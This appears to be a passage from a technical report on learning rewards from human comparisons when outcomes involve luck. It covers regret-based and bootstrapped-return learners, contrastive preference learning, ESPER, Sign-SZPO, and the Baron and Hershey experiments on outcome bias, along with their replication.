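When the learner knows that raters judge decisions, it searches for rewards whose regrets match the labels. In the safe/risky task, the average reward of the win and the loss must be 0.5 above the reward of the safe outcome. The true rewards of 11 for the win and −10 for the loss satisfy this. So do the swapped rewards of −10 and 11, which fail when the odds change, and a reward of 0.5 for each outcome. All three pairs make gambling the best action as long as the odds stay the same.

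With a 10% chance of winning, a learner that assigns a reward of 0.5 to both winning and losing still values the gamble at +0.5, although it is worth −7.9. The labels don't favour the true pair of rewards over this one, so a learner that prefers small rewards, as many do, would settle on 0.5 for both and keep gambling.

Labels from a second environment fix this. If the chance of winning is 40%, the gamble is worth 4.4 − 6 = −1.6, and raters pick it over the safe choice 17% of the time. The learner now has two equations for two unknowns, and the only solution is 11 for a win and −10 for a loss. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem for rewards learned from demonstrations. These rewards often fail in a new environment because they mix up what the person wants with how the first environment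 works. The paper's algorithm picks environments that constrain the reward in different ways, then asks for feedback that takes little effort to give in each. With the same feedback budget, it did better in unseen environments than a method that spread the questions evenly.

Regret also takes a lot of computation. The values V* and Q* depend on the reward function, so the learner has to solve the task again, at least approximately, each time it adjusts its estimate of that function.

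### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this cost by skipping the reward function. Their method uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a bonus, with weight α, for keeping its actions random. Under that objective, the best policy chooses action a in state s with probability

π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a) / α)

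where A* is the advantage with the bonus included. Taking logarithms gives A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s). The learner can therefore replace each advantage in the regret formula with α times the log-probability of the action under its own policy. A segment's score becomes the sum of these terms, with later steps discounted if the task calls for it. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the policy as the only thing to learn.

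In the safe/risky task with r_win = 11 and α = 1, the policy fitted to regret labels gambles in 62% of rounds, as often as the raters prefer the gamble. With α = 0.1, a policy fitted to the same labels gambles in 99.3% of rounds, because a smaller bonus for randomness makes it choose the worse action less often.

Hejna and colleagues prove that this method learns the optimal policy when given unlimited noisy regret labels. Action probabilities must add up to one, so the learner can't raise all the scores together, which avoids the problem of the arbitrary constant. With limited data, many policies still fit equally well, including some that put most of their probability on actions that appear in no clip. Hejna and colleagues handle this by multiplying the losing segment's score by a factor λ between 0 and 1. For example, one policy might give the chosen and rejected segments scores of −1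 and −2, and another −11 and −12. The plain loss is the same for both, because the scores differ by 1 in each case. With λ = 0.5, the differences become 0 and −5, so the loss is lower for the first policy, which stays closer to the data.

The main tests used six simulated robot-arm tasks. The synthetic labels were based on the regret of 64-step segments, as estimated by an agent that had mastered the tasks. P-IQL, a rival method, fitted summed rewards to the same labels and then ran reinforcement learning, so it mistook advantages for rewards. With one comparison for every two segments, contrastive preference learning beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy received the robot's state directly. When the policy received camera images, contrastive preference learning and P-IQL did about equally well on most tasks. Contrastive preference learning ran 1.6 times faster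 than P-IQL and needed about a quarter of the parameters. The small gap in several tests supports Knox and colleagues' view that the mistake often does little harm.

Because the labels came from regret, these tests do not show what happens when raters reward luck. The method would do badly with outcome labels, since its score depends only on states and actions. If 66% of the labels favored the gamble worth −9.1, it would gamble in 66% of rounds with α = 1 and in 99.9% with α = 0.1. It also has no reward function to use for replanning if the odds change.

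Hejna and colleagues also tested their method with 100 or 500 real human comparisons on simulated walking robots. On one dataset for a hopping robot, it scored 109, against 87 and 89 for two methods that learn rewards. On one dataset for a two-legged walker, it scored 48, against 72 and 77 for the other two. They suspect that the walker labels did not follow regret, because a single person produced them with rules planned in advance. This is plausible, but they offer it after seeing the result, and the experiment does not test it.

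Direct preference optimisation, a common way of training language models without a separate reward model, is the special case of contrastive preference learning in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses negative regret as the score for language-model preferences and derives a similar direct update of the policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on contrastive preference learning to learn safe behaviour from recorded data. Both methods assume that raters compare the quality of decisions, so both would make the same error if raters compared results.

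### Raters with mistaken beliefs

Raters who judge decisions may also be wrong about the odds. Suppose r_win is 9, so the gamble is worth −0.5, but the rater believes the chance of winning is 60% when it is 50%. The rater then values the gamble at 5.4 − 4 = +1.4 and picks it over the safe choice 80% of the time, so any learner that trusts these labels gambles.

A rater who judges outcomes can hold the same false belief about the odds without misleading the learner. The clip shows whether the gamble won, so the rater only has to say how good a win or a loss is. As long as the labels show how much each outcome matters, the learner combines those rewards with the true odds and plays safe. Raters who judge decisions, by contrast, pass their errors about the odds on to the learner.

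Marklund and Van Roy base their proposal on this advantage of outcomes. The bootstrapped return of a segment is its partial return plus V(sₙ), where V is the rater's own estimate of the reward still to come. The learner fits two functions at once, r for what the rater wants and V for what the rater expects. The rater's false beliefs about the future end up in V, which the learner discards when it plans.

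The theorem assumes that the rater's preferences between distributions over endless runs follow some reward function. It also assumes that the rater prefers clip A to clip B exactly when they would prefer the future they imagine after A to the one they imagine after B, even if they imagine those futures wrongly. Under these assumptions, any pair of r and V that reproduces all the rater's choices contains an r that ranks the distributions correctly.

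This is compatible with the finding that error-free comparisons can fail to settle a single gamble, because Marklund and Van Roy allow clips of every length, in environments where the starting point stops mattering in the long run. A long clip with many wins and losses works like a lottery whose odds are the frequencies of those outcomes, in the same way that a clip with two gambles settled the choice between 9 and 11. For short clips, Marklund and Van Roy also rely on logistic errors.

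One test used a grid of 25 squares. Two simulated raters both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one of them wrongly believed that the grid wraps around. Although the two made different choices, the learner recovered the same reward function from each. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for so small a grid. Learning was even slower when the raters' value estimates were larger, because those estimates then dominated the choices. Learning was faster when the raters compared only clips that ended in the same square, because the value estimates then cancel out.

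Marklund and Van Roy also work out which learners recover the rater's goal from unlimited data, when the learner knows the true odds.

| Raters choose by | Summed-reward learner | Regret learner | Bootstrapped-return learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with the right odds | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, with the wrong odds | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

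The bootstrapped-return learner does at least as well as the others in every row. But the "yes" entries for regret raters apply only to the environment in which the raters gave their labels, so they aren't guaranteed to hold if the odds change.

A learner that assumes raters judge regret can fail when they judge partial return, even when chance plays no part. In the paper's example, an agent in a good state can stay, for a slightly negative reward, or move, for a reward of 0, to a bad state where every step gives a reward of −1. A rater who looks only at the reward within a one-step clip prefers the move. The regret learner takes this to mean that moving is the better decision, so its agent moves to the bad state.

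Raters may also misjudge the agent's abilities. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people may judge an action by how well they expect this particular agent to act afterward, rather than how well a perfect agent would. In its human study, priming people with different beliefs about the agent's abilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount. These beliefs matter for risky actions. For example, a shortcut along a cliff is a good decision only for an agent that never slips.

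A rater may even be wrong about what happened in the clip, for example thinking that a robot hand has grasped a ball when the hand is only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes attributing the feedback to the behaviour the rater believed had occurred. The work is theoretical, and by its own account nobody can model such beliefs precisely.

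Raters who know the odds may still not weigh them as the formulas assume. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulates raters who follow cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which losses count for more than gains and people distort probabilities. A learner that assumed expected utility chose worse actions than one that modelled the distortion, and more data did not fix this. When the raters did follow expected utility, the simpler learner did better. For example, in the safe/risky task with r_win = 11, a rater who counts losses double values the gamble at 5.5 − 10 = −4.5 and refuses it. A learner that doesn't model loss aversion can fit this refusal only by inferring a false reward, such as −20 for the loss. Whether this is an error depends on whether one regards loss aversion as a mistake or as part of what the rater wants.

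### Values mistaken for rewards

Most reward learners still assume that raters judge a clip by its summed rewards, so they can go wrong when raters look beyond the end of the clip. Marklund and Van Roy show that a lucky ending can reverse the learned order of two actions. In one state, action a gives a reward of 0 and action b gives 0.5. The clip of a ends in a state with a value of +1, and the clip of b ends in one with a value of −1. Adding each reward to the final state's value gives bootstrapped returns of 1 and −0.5, so the rater picks the clip with a 82% of the time. If this pair appears often enough in the data, the learner concludes that a has the higher reward. If each action leads to each ending equally often and the pairs reflect this, the rater picks b in 59% of comparisons and the learner gets the order right. The error arises when one action has better luck than the other in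 the clips chosen for comparison.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a second problem, which remains even when the selection is fair. The paper considers one-step comparisons in which both clips start in the same state and the reward depends only on the state. If raters judge by bootstrapped return and the learner assumes they judge by summed rewards, the learned reward of each state equals that state's value plus a constant. The agent then treats a state that is useful for reaching a goal as a goal in itself.

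The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to move to the next state, a stepping stone, has a small chance of success. The stepping stone has a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the common state. If the chance of success is 1 in 15 and the goal's reward is 20, the best policy earns 19 points in an average cycle of 17 steps, or 1.1 per step. The learned rewards, with the common state set to 0, are 16.8 for the stepping stone and 18.9 for the goal. Under these rewards, staying on the stepping stone earns 16.8 per step, while the full cycle earns 2.1. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

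A small error in the learned reward can make staying at the stepping stone look better than completing the cycle. If success takes 100 attempts on average and the learner gives the stepping stone a reward of +1 instead of −1, staying there appears to earn 1 per step and the full cycle only 0.2. Marklund and colleagues prove this sensitivity only for their own example, but they expect it wherever an agent can rarely revisit the rewarding states and can stay in states that merely lead to them.

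The outcome is better if raters judge by the change in expected return, which also subtracts the value of the starting state. A learner whose reward function takes the states before and after each step as inputs can then fit r + V*(s′) − V*(s). This is the true reward with potential shaping, so it has the same optimal policies, even after the odds change. In the safe/risky task with r_win = 11, the fitted rewards would be 10.5 for a win, −0.5 for the safe choice and −10.5 for a loss. At a 10% chance of winning, the gamble averages −8.4, which is 7.9 below the safe choice, the correct gap. But the learner can learn to subtract the starting value from the labels only if some pairs start in different states. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that both segments in a pair start in the same state, as many comparisons do, so the starting value cancels.

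## Simulations in environments with random transitions

Computer programs can stand in for raters. They answer thousands of questions by a known rule, so researchers can check whether gambles still cause problems when labels are limited.

### Grids with risky squares

Knox and colleagues built 5 × 5 grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent loses 1 point per move unless the move enters an end square, which finishes the run. One end square is safe and gives 50 points. Each grid also has one, two or seven risky end squares, each of which gives either r_win or r_lose with equal probability.

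A clip shows three random moves from a random square, and the learner gets 3,000 labelled pairs. The simulated rater compares either reward sums or regrets, with or without logistic noise. The learner knows which of the two the rater compares and always assumes logistic noise. A planning algorithm then finds the best policy under the learned reward function. On the paper's scale, random moves score 0, the best policy scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. (The printed formula divides by the best policy's reward alone, but the best policy scores 1 only if one divides by its lead over random moves.)

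The table gives the share of grids in which the learned policy was near-optimal. The first row, calculated for this report, gives a risky square's average reward for comparison with the safe square's 50.

| | r_win = 1, r_lose = −50 | r_win = 1,000, r_lose = −50 | r_win = 100, r_lose = −1 | r_win = 100, r_lose = −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay of a risky square | −24.5 | 475 | 49.5 | −450 |
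| Regret labels, noise-free | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Regret labels, noisy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Summed-reward labels, noise-free | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Summed-reward labels, noisy | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The text reports 20 random grids, but the table's caption gives 10 for each pair of payoffs. Four pairs with 10 grids each would make 40, so either Knox and colleagues reused layouts or one of the numbers is wrong. Every entry in the table is either all successes or all failures, which makes the pattern clear, but ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

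With rewards of 1 and −50, even a win is worse than the safe square. The order of the outcomes is enough to determine the better choice, so all four kinds of label lead to a good policy. With rewards of 100 and −1, the risky square gives half a point less than the safe one on average, which is less than the penalty for one step. An agent that misjudges this gamble loses little beyond the penalty for its extra steps, so this column hardly tests the learner.

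The other two columns do test it. The agent should head for a risky square when the payoffs are 1,000 and −50, and avoid risky squares when they are 100 and −1,000. Noise-free summed-reward labels failed in both cases, while noisy ones succeeded only when the gamble was bad.

Knox and colleagues write only that the results support their proof about noise-free labels. They don't explain why noise helped in one column and not in the other. The explanation can't be that the rater's errors revealed the sizes of the rewards when the payoffs were 100 and −1,000. In both columns, a loss ranks below a clip that reaches no end square, which ranks below the safe square, which ranks below a win. The smallest gap between any two of these kinds of clip is 47 points, so a rater with logistic noise gets their order wrong less than once in 10²⁰ comparisons. The noise changes labels only between clips that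 differ by a few steps, and those gaps are the same in both columns.

So for a given grid, the noisy labels look the same whichever of the two payoff pairs is true. A learner with the same data ends up with the same policy, which can be right in only one of the columns. This learner evidently favoured the safe square, which happened to be correct for 100 and −1,000.

Noise-free labels are also the same in both columns, yet the learner failed in both. A likely reason follows from the widest-margin result that Soudry and colleagues proved for gradient descent. If the learner fits one reward to each kind of outcome, the widest margin gives −1 for a step, −4 for a loss, 0 for the safe square and 3 for a win. The risky square then averages −0.5, only 0.5 below the safe square. Each extra step loses 1, so the agent walks to the nearest end square, which is a bad policy with either pair of payoffs.

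With noisy labels, the rater's occasional errors about single steps keep the fitted reward per step near −1, while the gaps between the outcomes keep growing during training. The safe square's advantage grows until it outweighs the penalty for many steps, so the agent always goes there. This account fits the table, but it is a calculation, not a finding of the paper. Knox and colleagues also trained with Adam, an optimiser with a somewhat different bias.

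The summed-reward learner performs well when transitions are not random. In 100 randomly generated grids without chance transitions, it reached a near-optimal policy in 91 after 3,000 labels, compared with 96 for the regret learner.

Regret labels worked in every column because, as in the safe/risky task, they change with the best action. From a square next to both kinds of end square, entering the safe one has a regret of 425 when the risky payoffs are 1,000 and −50. When they are 100 and −1,000, entering the risky one has a regret of 500.

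The regret learner prepares a set of policies in advance to avoid solving the whole task after every update. For each policy, it calculates the expected number of steps, wins, losses and safe endings from each state. Multiplying these expected counts by the current reward estimates gives the policy's value, and the highest value in the set is the estimate of V*. The expected counts depend on the transition probabilities, so the learner must be given these or estimate them while it is still fitting the reward function.

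Every learner in the table was matched to the kind of rater that produced its labels. Knox and colleagues tested mismatched pairs only in grids without random transitions, where the summed-reward learner did better with regret labels than the regret learner did with summed-reward labels.

### Policies that imitate lucky runs

Lucky runs also distort learning in a family of methods that use no raters. These methods imitate recorded runs instead of learning by trial and error. A program learns to predict the recorded agent's action from the state and the total reward that the run went on to earn. The user then asks for a high total to get good behaviour. Decision Transformer, from 2021, is a well-known example.

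Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* why this fails when outcomes depend on chance. In their simplest example, an agent chooses once among three actions, and the recorded data contain each equally often. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third averages −5. Among the runs that received exactly 1, two thirds took the certain action and one third won the gamble. When asked for a total of 1, a program copies these proportions, so it gambles a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17. More data don't help, because selecting runs with a total of 1 leaves out every losing gamble.

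Their theorem shows that such a program can reach a target reliably if and only if knowing that a run reached the target gives no extra information about how the chance events in that run turned out. "Took the certain action" meets this condition, but "earned 1" does not, since an agent that gambled and earned 1 must have won.

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each run's total with an average over similar runs:

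1. A neural network sorts the runs into groups. Training penalises it when the group label helps a second network predict the environment's next state, which keeps information about luck out of the label. Training also favours labels that help predict the agent's actions, since otherwise one group for all runs would do.
2. Each run receives the average total of its group.
3. The program learns to imitate actions given this average instead of the run's own total.

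In the gambling example, the ideal groups are the three actions. With these groups, a winning gamble is labeled −2.5, the value of its action, and a program asked for a value of 1 takes the action with a certain outcome.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, which estimates action values from recorded data. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent fails to place a tile in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and part of the data comes from a player who always drops tiles there. In their version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the agent gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The table shows the best average score on each task, out of a maximum of 1.

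| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

According to the paper's text, Decision Transformer's best Connect Four score is 0.2, a win rate of 60%, so the size of ESPER's lead on that task is unclear. The evidence from 2048 is stronger, because Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them. Each score comes from only three random seeds. ESPER also needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues acknowledge that its training can be sensitive to settings.

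Among methods that learn from comparisons, contrastive preference learning is the closest parallel, because it also copies the actions in lucky clips if raters prefer them.

### Averaging over many runs

ESPER's group averages work because luck averages out to zero over many outcomes. In the safe/risky task with r_win = 11, a single gamble's reward is 10.5 points above or below its average of 0.5. The average of n gambles is typically about 10.5/√n from 0.5, which is 1.05 for 100 gambles and 0.33 for 1,000. If a rater compares the totals of 1,000 gambles and 1,000 safe choices, the gambles have the higher total 93% of the time, compared with 62% for ten of each. Reaching 99% takes about 2,400 of each.

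It matters whether the averaging happens before or after the rater compares runs. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) trains a policy from comparisons without learning a reward function. It makes a small random change to the policy, collects runs from the old and new versions, and has raters compare them in pairs. If the new version wins the majority of votes, the policy moves in the direction of the change, and otherwise it moves the opposite way. Because the algorithm uses only the winner of the vote, it doesn't require knowing how the raters' errors depend on the size of the gap between two runs.

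The paper's theory lets a rater compare two batches of D runs by average reward and takes a majority vote over N such pairs. Increasing N makes the vote more precise, but only increasing D reduces the effect of luck on each comparison.

An example from their appendix shows the difference. Policy A always earns 1. Policy B earns 2 with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise has a 20% chance of earning 5 and an 80% chance of earning 0. B earns 1.1 on average, so it is better. But an error-free rater who compares single runs prefers B only 28% of the time, so a majority vote picks A, and adding votes makes this wrong result more certain. When the rater compares batches of ten runs, B is preferred about 53% of the time, and with batches of 100 about 69%, counting ties as half.

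Zhang and Ying prove that the smallest difference in average reward that such votes can reliably detect shrinks at least as fast as 1/√D, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also point out that people may not be able to judge the average of a large batch, which limits how large D can be in practice.

*Chance outcomes and luck in reward learning from comparisons* tests the algorithm in a 5 × 5 grid with random transitions. On average, half of the squares carry a reward drawn from a normal distribution. The agent starts in the centre and takes ten steps, and half the time a random disturbance determines its move. All algorithms collect 1,000 runs between policy updates, and 100 simulated raters compare the runs one pair at a time (D = 1).

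When the raters made logistic errors, Sign-SZPO did about as well as the best rival methods, which were given the error formula. In a second test, the probability of preferring a run rose linearly with the reward gap, but the rivals still used the logistic formula. Sign-SZPO again learned quickly. A method that fits a reward function first, as Christiano and colleagues did, ended with a much worse policy than it did in the logistic test.

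This is a mild test of luck because the disturbances help an agent about as easily as they hurt it, so the better policy probably also wins most single comparisons. The straight-line raters avoid the problem altogether. Their preference for a run grows in proportion to the gap, so the average vote is proportional to the average gap, and with enough votes the majority always favours the better policy. Zhang and Ying suggest that single runs were enough in their experiments because the tasks had a regular structure and little reward noise, or because the policies were still far from optimal. They did not run the algorithm on a task with a rare prize or a rare disaster, where, judging by their own example, it would have trouble.

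### Raters who see the odds and still avoid risk

Even a rater who sees the full range of results may not rank actions by their average result. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* tests this with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. The robot chooses among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action, the simulation runs 50 random continuations and records five features of each: distance kept from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress towards the goal, path smoothness, and collisions. The true reward is a fixed weighted sum of these features.

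The simulated rater compares two actions using all 50 results from each, so a single lucky run has little influence. Very rare events are still a problem, since an event with a 1% chance per run has a 61% chance of never occurring in 50 runs.

Some of the raters rank actions by average reward, which economists call expected utility. Others follow cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. These raters measure outcomes from a reference point, give losses extra weight, and inflate small probabilities.

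With the study's standard settings, a gain of x counts as x^0.88 and a loss of x as −2.25 × x^0.88. A probability p counts as exp(−(−ln p)^γ), where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, so a 1% chance of a loss counts as 5.7%. A second group of simulated raters has stronger distortions, with losses multiplied by 3.

Together, these distortions can cause a much larger error in the learned reward than loss aversion did in the safe/risky task. Suppose a fast route gains 2 points in 99% of runs and ends in a collision worth −100 in the other 1%. It averages 0.98, which is better than a slow route worth 0. The rater with standard settings values the fast route at 0.94 × 1.84 − 0.057 × 129 = −5.6 and prefers the slow one. To match this value, a learner that assumes expected utility and is given the gain of 2 must assign the collision a reward of about −760.

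The false reward then fails when the odds change. If the chance of a collision drops to 0.1%, the learner values the fast route at +1.2, but the rater still values it at −1.1. No single collision reward fits the rater at both odds, which helps explain why extra labels did not fix the expected-utility learner in the study. The other learner avoided the problem by estimating the rater's distortions along with the reward weights.

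The evidence is preliminary. Each result averages five random seeds, the paper reports the regrets only as curves, and no people took part. The study also measures each learner against the action that the simulated rater would choose, so a learner that copies the rater's aversion to small risks scores well even if a person would reject that aversion after seeing the odds.

### Rules chosen by the experimenter

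In all three studies with simulated raters, the experimenter wrote the rule the raters followed, so the results cannot show which rule people follow. Knox and colleagues' regret raters know the exact value of every move in the grid. Their perfect scores show that such labels are enough for the learner, but not whether a person could supply them. The pedestrian study supports matching the learner to the rater, but a designer cannot learn from a simulation which learner matches people.

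The experimenter also sets the scale of the rewards, which matters here as it did in the safe/risky task. If Knox and colleagues had divided every reward by 100, the best policies would have been the same. But a noisy summed-reward rater would have preferred a win to the safe square 99.99% of the time when the payoffs were 1,000 and −50, and only 62% of the time when they were 100 and −1,000. The learner could then have told the two cases apart, and might not have failed as it does in the table.

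Finally, simulated raters make their errors independently. Zhang and Ying's majority vote works well under that assumption because independent errors cancel out. If people share a tendency to favour lucky runs, they will tend to make the same errors, and collecting more votes will make the wrong answer more likely to win.

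## Laboratory experiments on outcome bias

For decades, psychologists have tested whether luck affects how people judge decisions, mostly with stories about surgery and bets. A typical experiment describes a risky decision, its odds and its outcome, which is good in one version and bad in the other. The versions have the same regret and differ only in the luck term, so someone who judges only the decision should rate them equally.

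### When an outcome is fair evidence

The outcome of a decision can be evidence of its quality, so taking it into account is not always a mistake. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separate the fair cases from the unfair ones by asking whether information was available only to the decision maker, only to the person judging the decision, or to both.

The judge knows the outcome, but the decision maker couldn't have known it when choosing. If the decision maker knew other things that the judge doesn't, the outcome is a clue to what they were. A judge who doesn't know how risky an operation looked beforehand can reasonably take a death as a sign that it looked risky. People can also learn from outcomes about the odds for next time. Drawing a red card from a deck of unknown make-up suggests that the deck holds many red cards, but there is nothing to learn from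 drawing one from an ordinary deck, because its make-up is already known.

To demonstrate outcome bias, an experiment has to give the judge everything the decision maker knew, including the odds. The outcome then adds no information about the quality of the decision, so any effect it has on the rating is an error.

A rater watching an unfamiliar agent can usually learn something from the outcome, because one short clip doesn't show how often a move fails and the agent may have information that the video leaves out. Suppose a rater thinks a jump succeeds either 90% or 50% of the time and finds both equally likely, which makes 70% overall. By Bayes' rule, this estimate rises to 76% after one clip of a successful jump and falls to 57% after one clip of a failed jump. A careful rater will therefore think better of the jump after a success, and this is not a bias.

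The learner can still go wrong with such labels. In the gamble with a rare loss of 100, a rater who has only seen wins has good reason to approve. But the learner may be able to work out the odds from thousands of recorded attempts, so a rater's guess from one clip adds little. Raters who watch the same agent for hours gradually learn the odds, and outcomes should then affect their answers less. If the effect stays as strong as before, it is outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's sense.

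### Identical decisions about surgery

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments, mostly on students at the University of Pennsylvania. The table covers the first four. The lead is the average rating of decisions with good outcomes minus the average rating of the same decisions with bad outcomes.

| Experiment | Subjects | What they rated | Scale | Lead of good outcomes | Lead as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
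| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | −3 to 3 | 0.70 | 12% |
| 2 | 41 | Surgery chosen by a physician | −30 to 30 | 4.97 | 8% |
| 2 | 41 | Surgery chosen by the patient | −30 to 30 | 4.15 | 7% |
| 2 | 41 | Ordering or skipping a cancer test | −30 to 30 | 6.95 | 12% |
| 3 | 40 | Money gambles | −30 to 30 | 9.91 | 17% |
| 4 | 29 | Physicians' decisions | −30 to 30 | 2.90 | 5% |
| 4 | 25 | Physicians' competence | 0 to 100 | 3.41 | 3% |

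(For the cancer test, the text of the paper prints 3.50, which is half the lead that its own table of averages gives.)

In Experiment 1, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3, meaning the decision was inexcusable, to 3, meaning it was clearly correct and its opposite inexcusable. The instructions reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. On average, students rated this decision 0.85 (mildly correct) when the operation succeeded and −0.05 (neutral) when the man died.

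Every subject rated both the success and failure versions, which were far apart in the questionnaire. Across 140 such pairs, subjects rated the success higher in 44.3% and the failure higher in 9.3%, and gave equal ratings in the rest. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. The effect also varied between cases. Ratings of a physician who ordered a worthless test and then treated the patient anyway were nearly identical after a cure (1.15) and after a failure (1.20).

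Experiment 2 tested one explanation, that an outcome draws attention to the arguments it fits. On this account, a death on the operating table would make the risk of death seem a stronger reason against operating, even to someone trying to ignore the death. The 41 subjects rated how much each argument for and against the decision mattered. When a physician had chosen surgery, a good outcome raised the importance of the favourable arguments relative to the others. The outcome had no reliable effect on the importance of the arguments when the patient had chosen or when the decision concerned a test, although it still affected ratings of the decision in those cases. Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference.

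### Gambles on a roulette wheel

Subjects may doubt that a physician knew only what the story mentions. In Experiment 3, they therefore rated choices about 16 money gambles and were told to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the outcomes, so there was no hidden information to infer. In one problem, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. When he took the gamble, the average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

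The winning choice's lead of 9.91 over all such pairs was the largest in the four experiments. Subjects rated the winning choice higher in 60.0% of pairs and the losing choice higher in 11.9%. With ties split evenly, they favoured the winner 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the medical cases in Experiment 1. A rater who judged only regret would favour the winner 50% of the time, and one who added up rewards would nearly always favour it. These subjects fall in between, although they rated the cases separately and were not asked to choose between them.

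Ratings also depended on the result of the option that the man did not take. Taking the certain $200 received a rating of 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Across the problems, the average difference was 5.03 points.

This second effect matters for pairs of clips. If one clip shows the safe choice and the other shows the gamble, the rater also sees the loss the cautious agent avoided or the win it missed. Both effects then shift the comparison in the same direction. In the $200 problem, the safe choice led the gamble by only 1.8 points when the gamble won (9.3 against 7.5), but by 21.6 points when it lost (15.1 against −6.5). This swing of about 20 points is much larger than the average gap between the two choices, which is about 6 points when each result is weighted by its odds.

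### Whether subjects meant to judge the outcome

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects of Experiment 1 whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven still rated decisions with good results higher. This suggests that their ratings were not simply correct answers to a different question, as they would be if the subjects had taken "a good decision" to mean one that worked out well. Four of the eight claimed that outcomes had not influenced them, but they rated decisions with good results 0.72 higher on average, about the same difference as for the whole group.

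In Experiment 4, subjects read that the physician had no more information than they did and that other staff carried out every operation, so a death could not reflect the physician's poor surgical skill. They rated the decision and predicted the physician's future competence, imagining that prospective patients would use the prediction to choose a doctor. The analysis excluded ratings from anyone who thought the ratings should take outcomes into account. Among the remaining subjects, good outcomes still raised both ratings, though by less than in the earlier experiments. Some subjects who expected one lucky result to carry over into later decisions explained why. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", as if luck were a personal trait.

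In Experiment 5, no subject saw the same decision with two outcomes, which removed any hint that the study was about outcomes. The 111 subjects were taking Baron's course on thinking and decision-making. They imagined a fellow student choosing a deck of cards twice on behalf of both of them, with each of them getting $20 if the card was red. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of colours. The student picked each deck once and either won both times or lost both times. Subjects then stated whether they would let the student choose for them again, and at what price.

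After two wins, 18 subjects became more willing and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The rest did not change. When the student had started with the unknown deck, a red card was a reason to stay with that deck and a black card was a reason to leave it. The student always switched, so the losing student had made the better choice, but subjects still trusted the winner more.

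None of the five experiments rules out the possibility that subjects disbelieved what they read about the decision maker's knowledge. Baron and Hershey reply that disbelief without a good reason is an error. In reward learning, telling raters the odds may therefore not be enough, since they may revise those odds after watching the clip without saying so.

### A replication with 692 people

Experiment 1 had only 20 subjects, so its estimate of the effect was imprecise. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants and published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Each participant read only one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed.

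| Who decided | Average after success | Average after failure | Effect size d | Original d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The effect size d is the difference between the average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The new effects are bigger than the originals, but the two studies are hard to compare because the 1988 subjects rated both versions. The checks that participants had to pass before rating may have inflated the effect, since one of them asked whether the operation had succeeded. The question as printed also asked participants only to evaluate the decision, without the reminder about the quality of thinking. The replication is strong evidence that the effect exists in this medical story, but it does not show how large the effect is elsewhere.

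Participants also disagreed more about failures than about successes. The standard deviation of the ratings was about 0.8 after a success and between 1.4 and 1.6 after a failure. Some people apparently punished the failure heavily while others ignored it. The average hides this difference, but a learner would receive it as conflicting labels.

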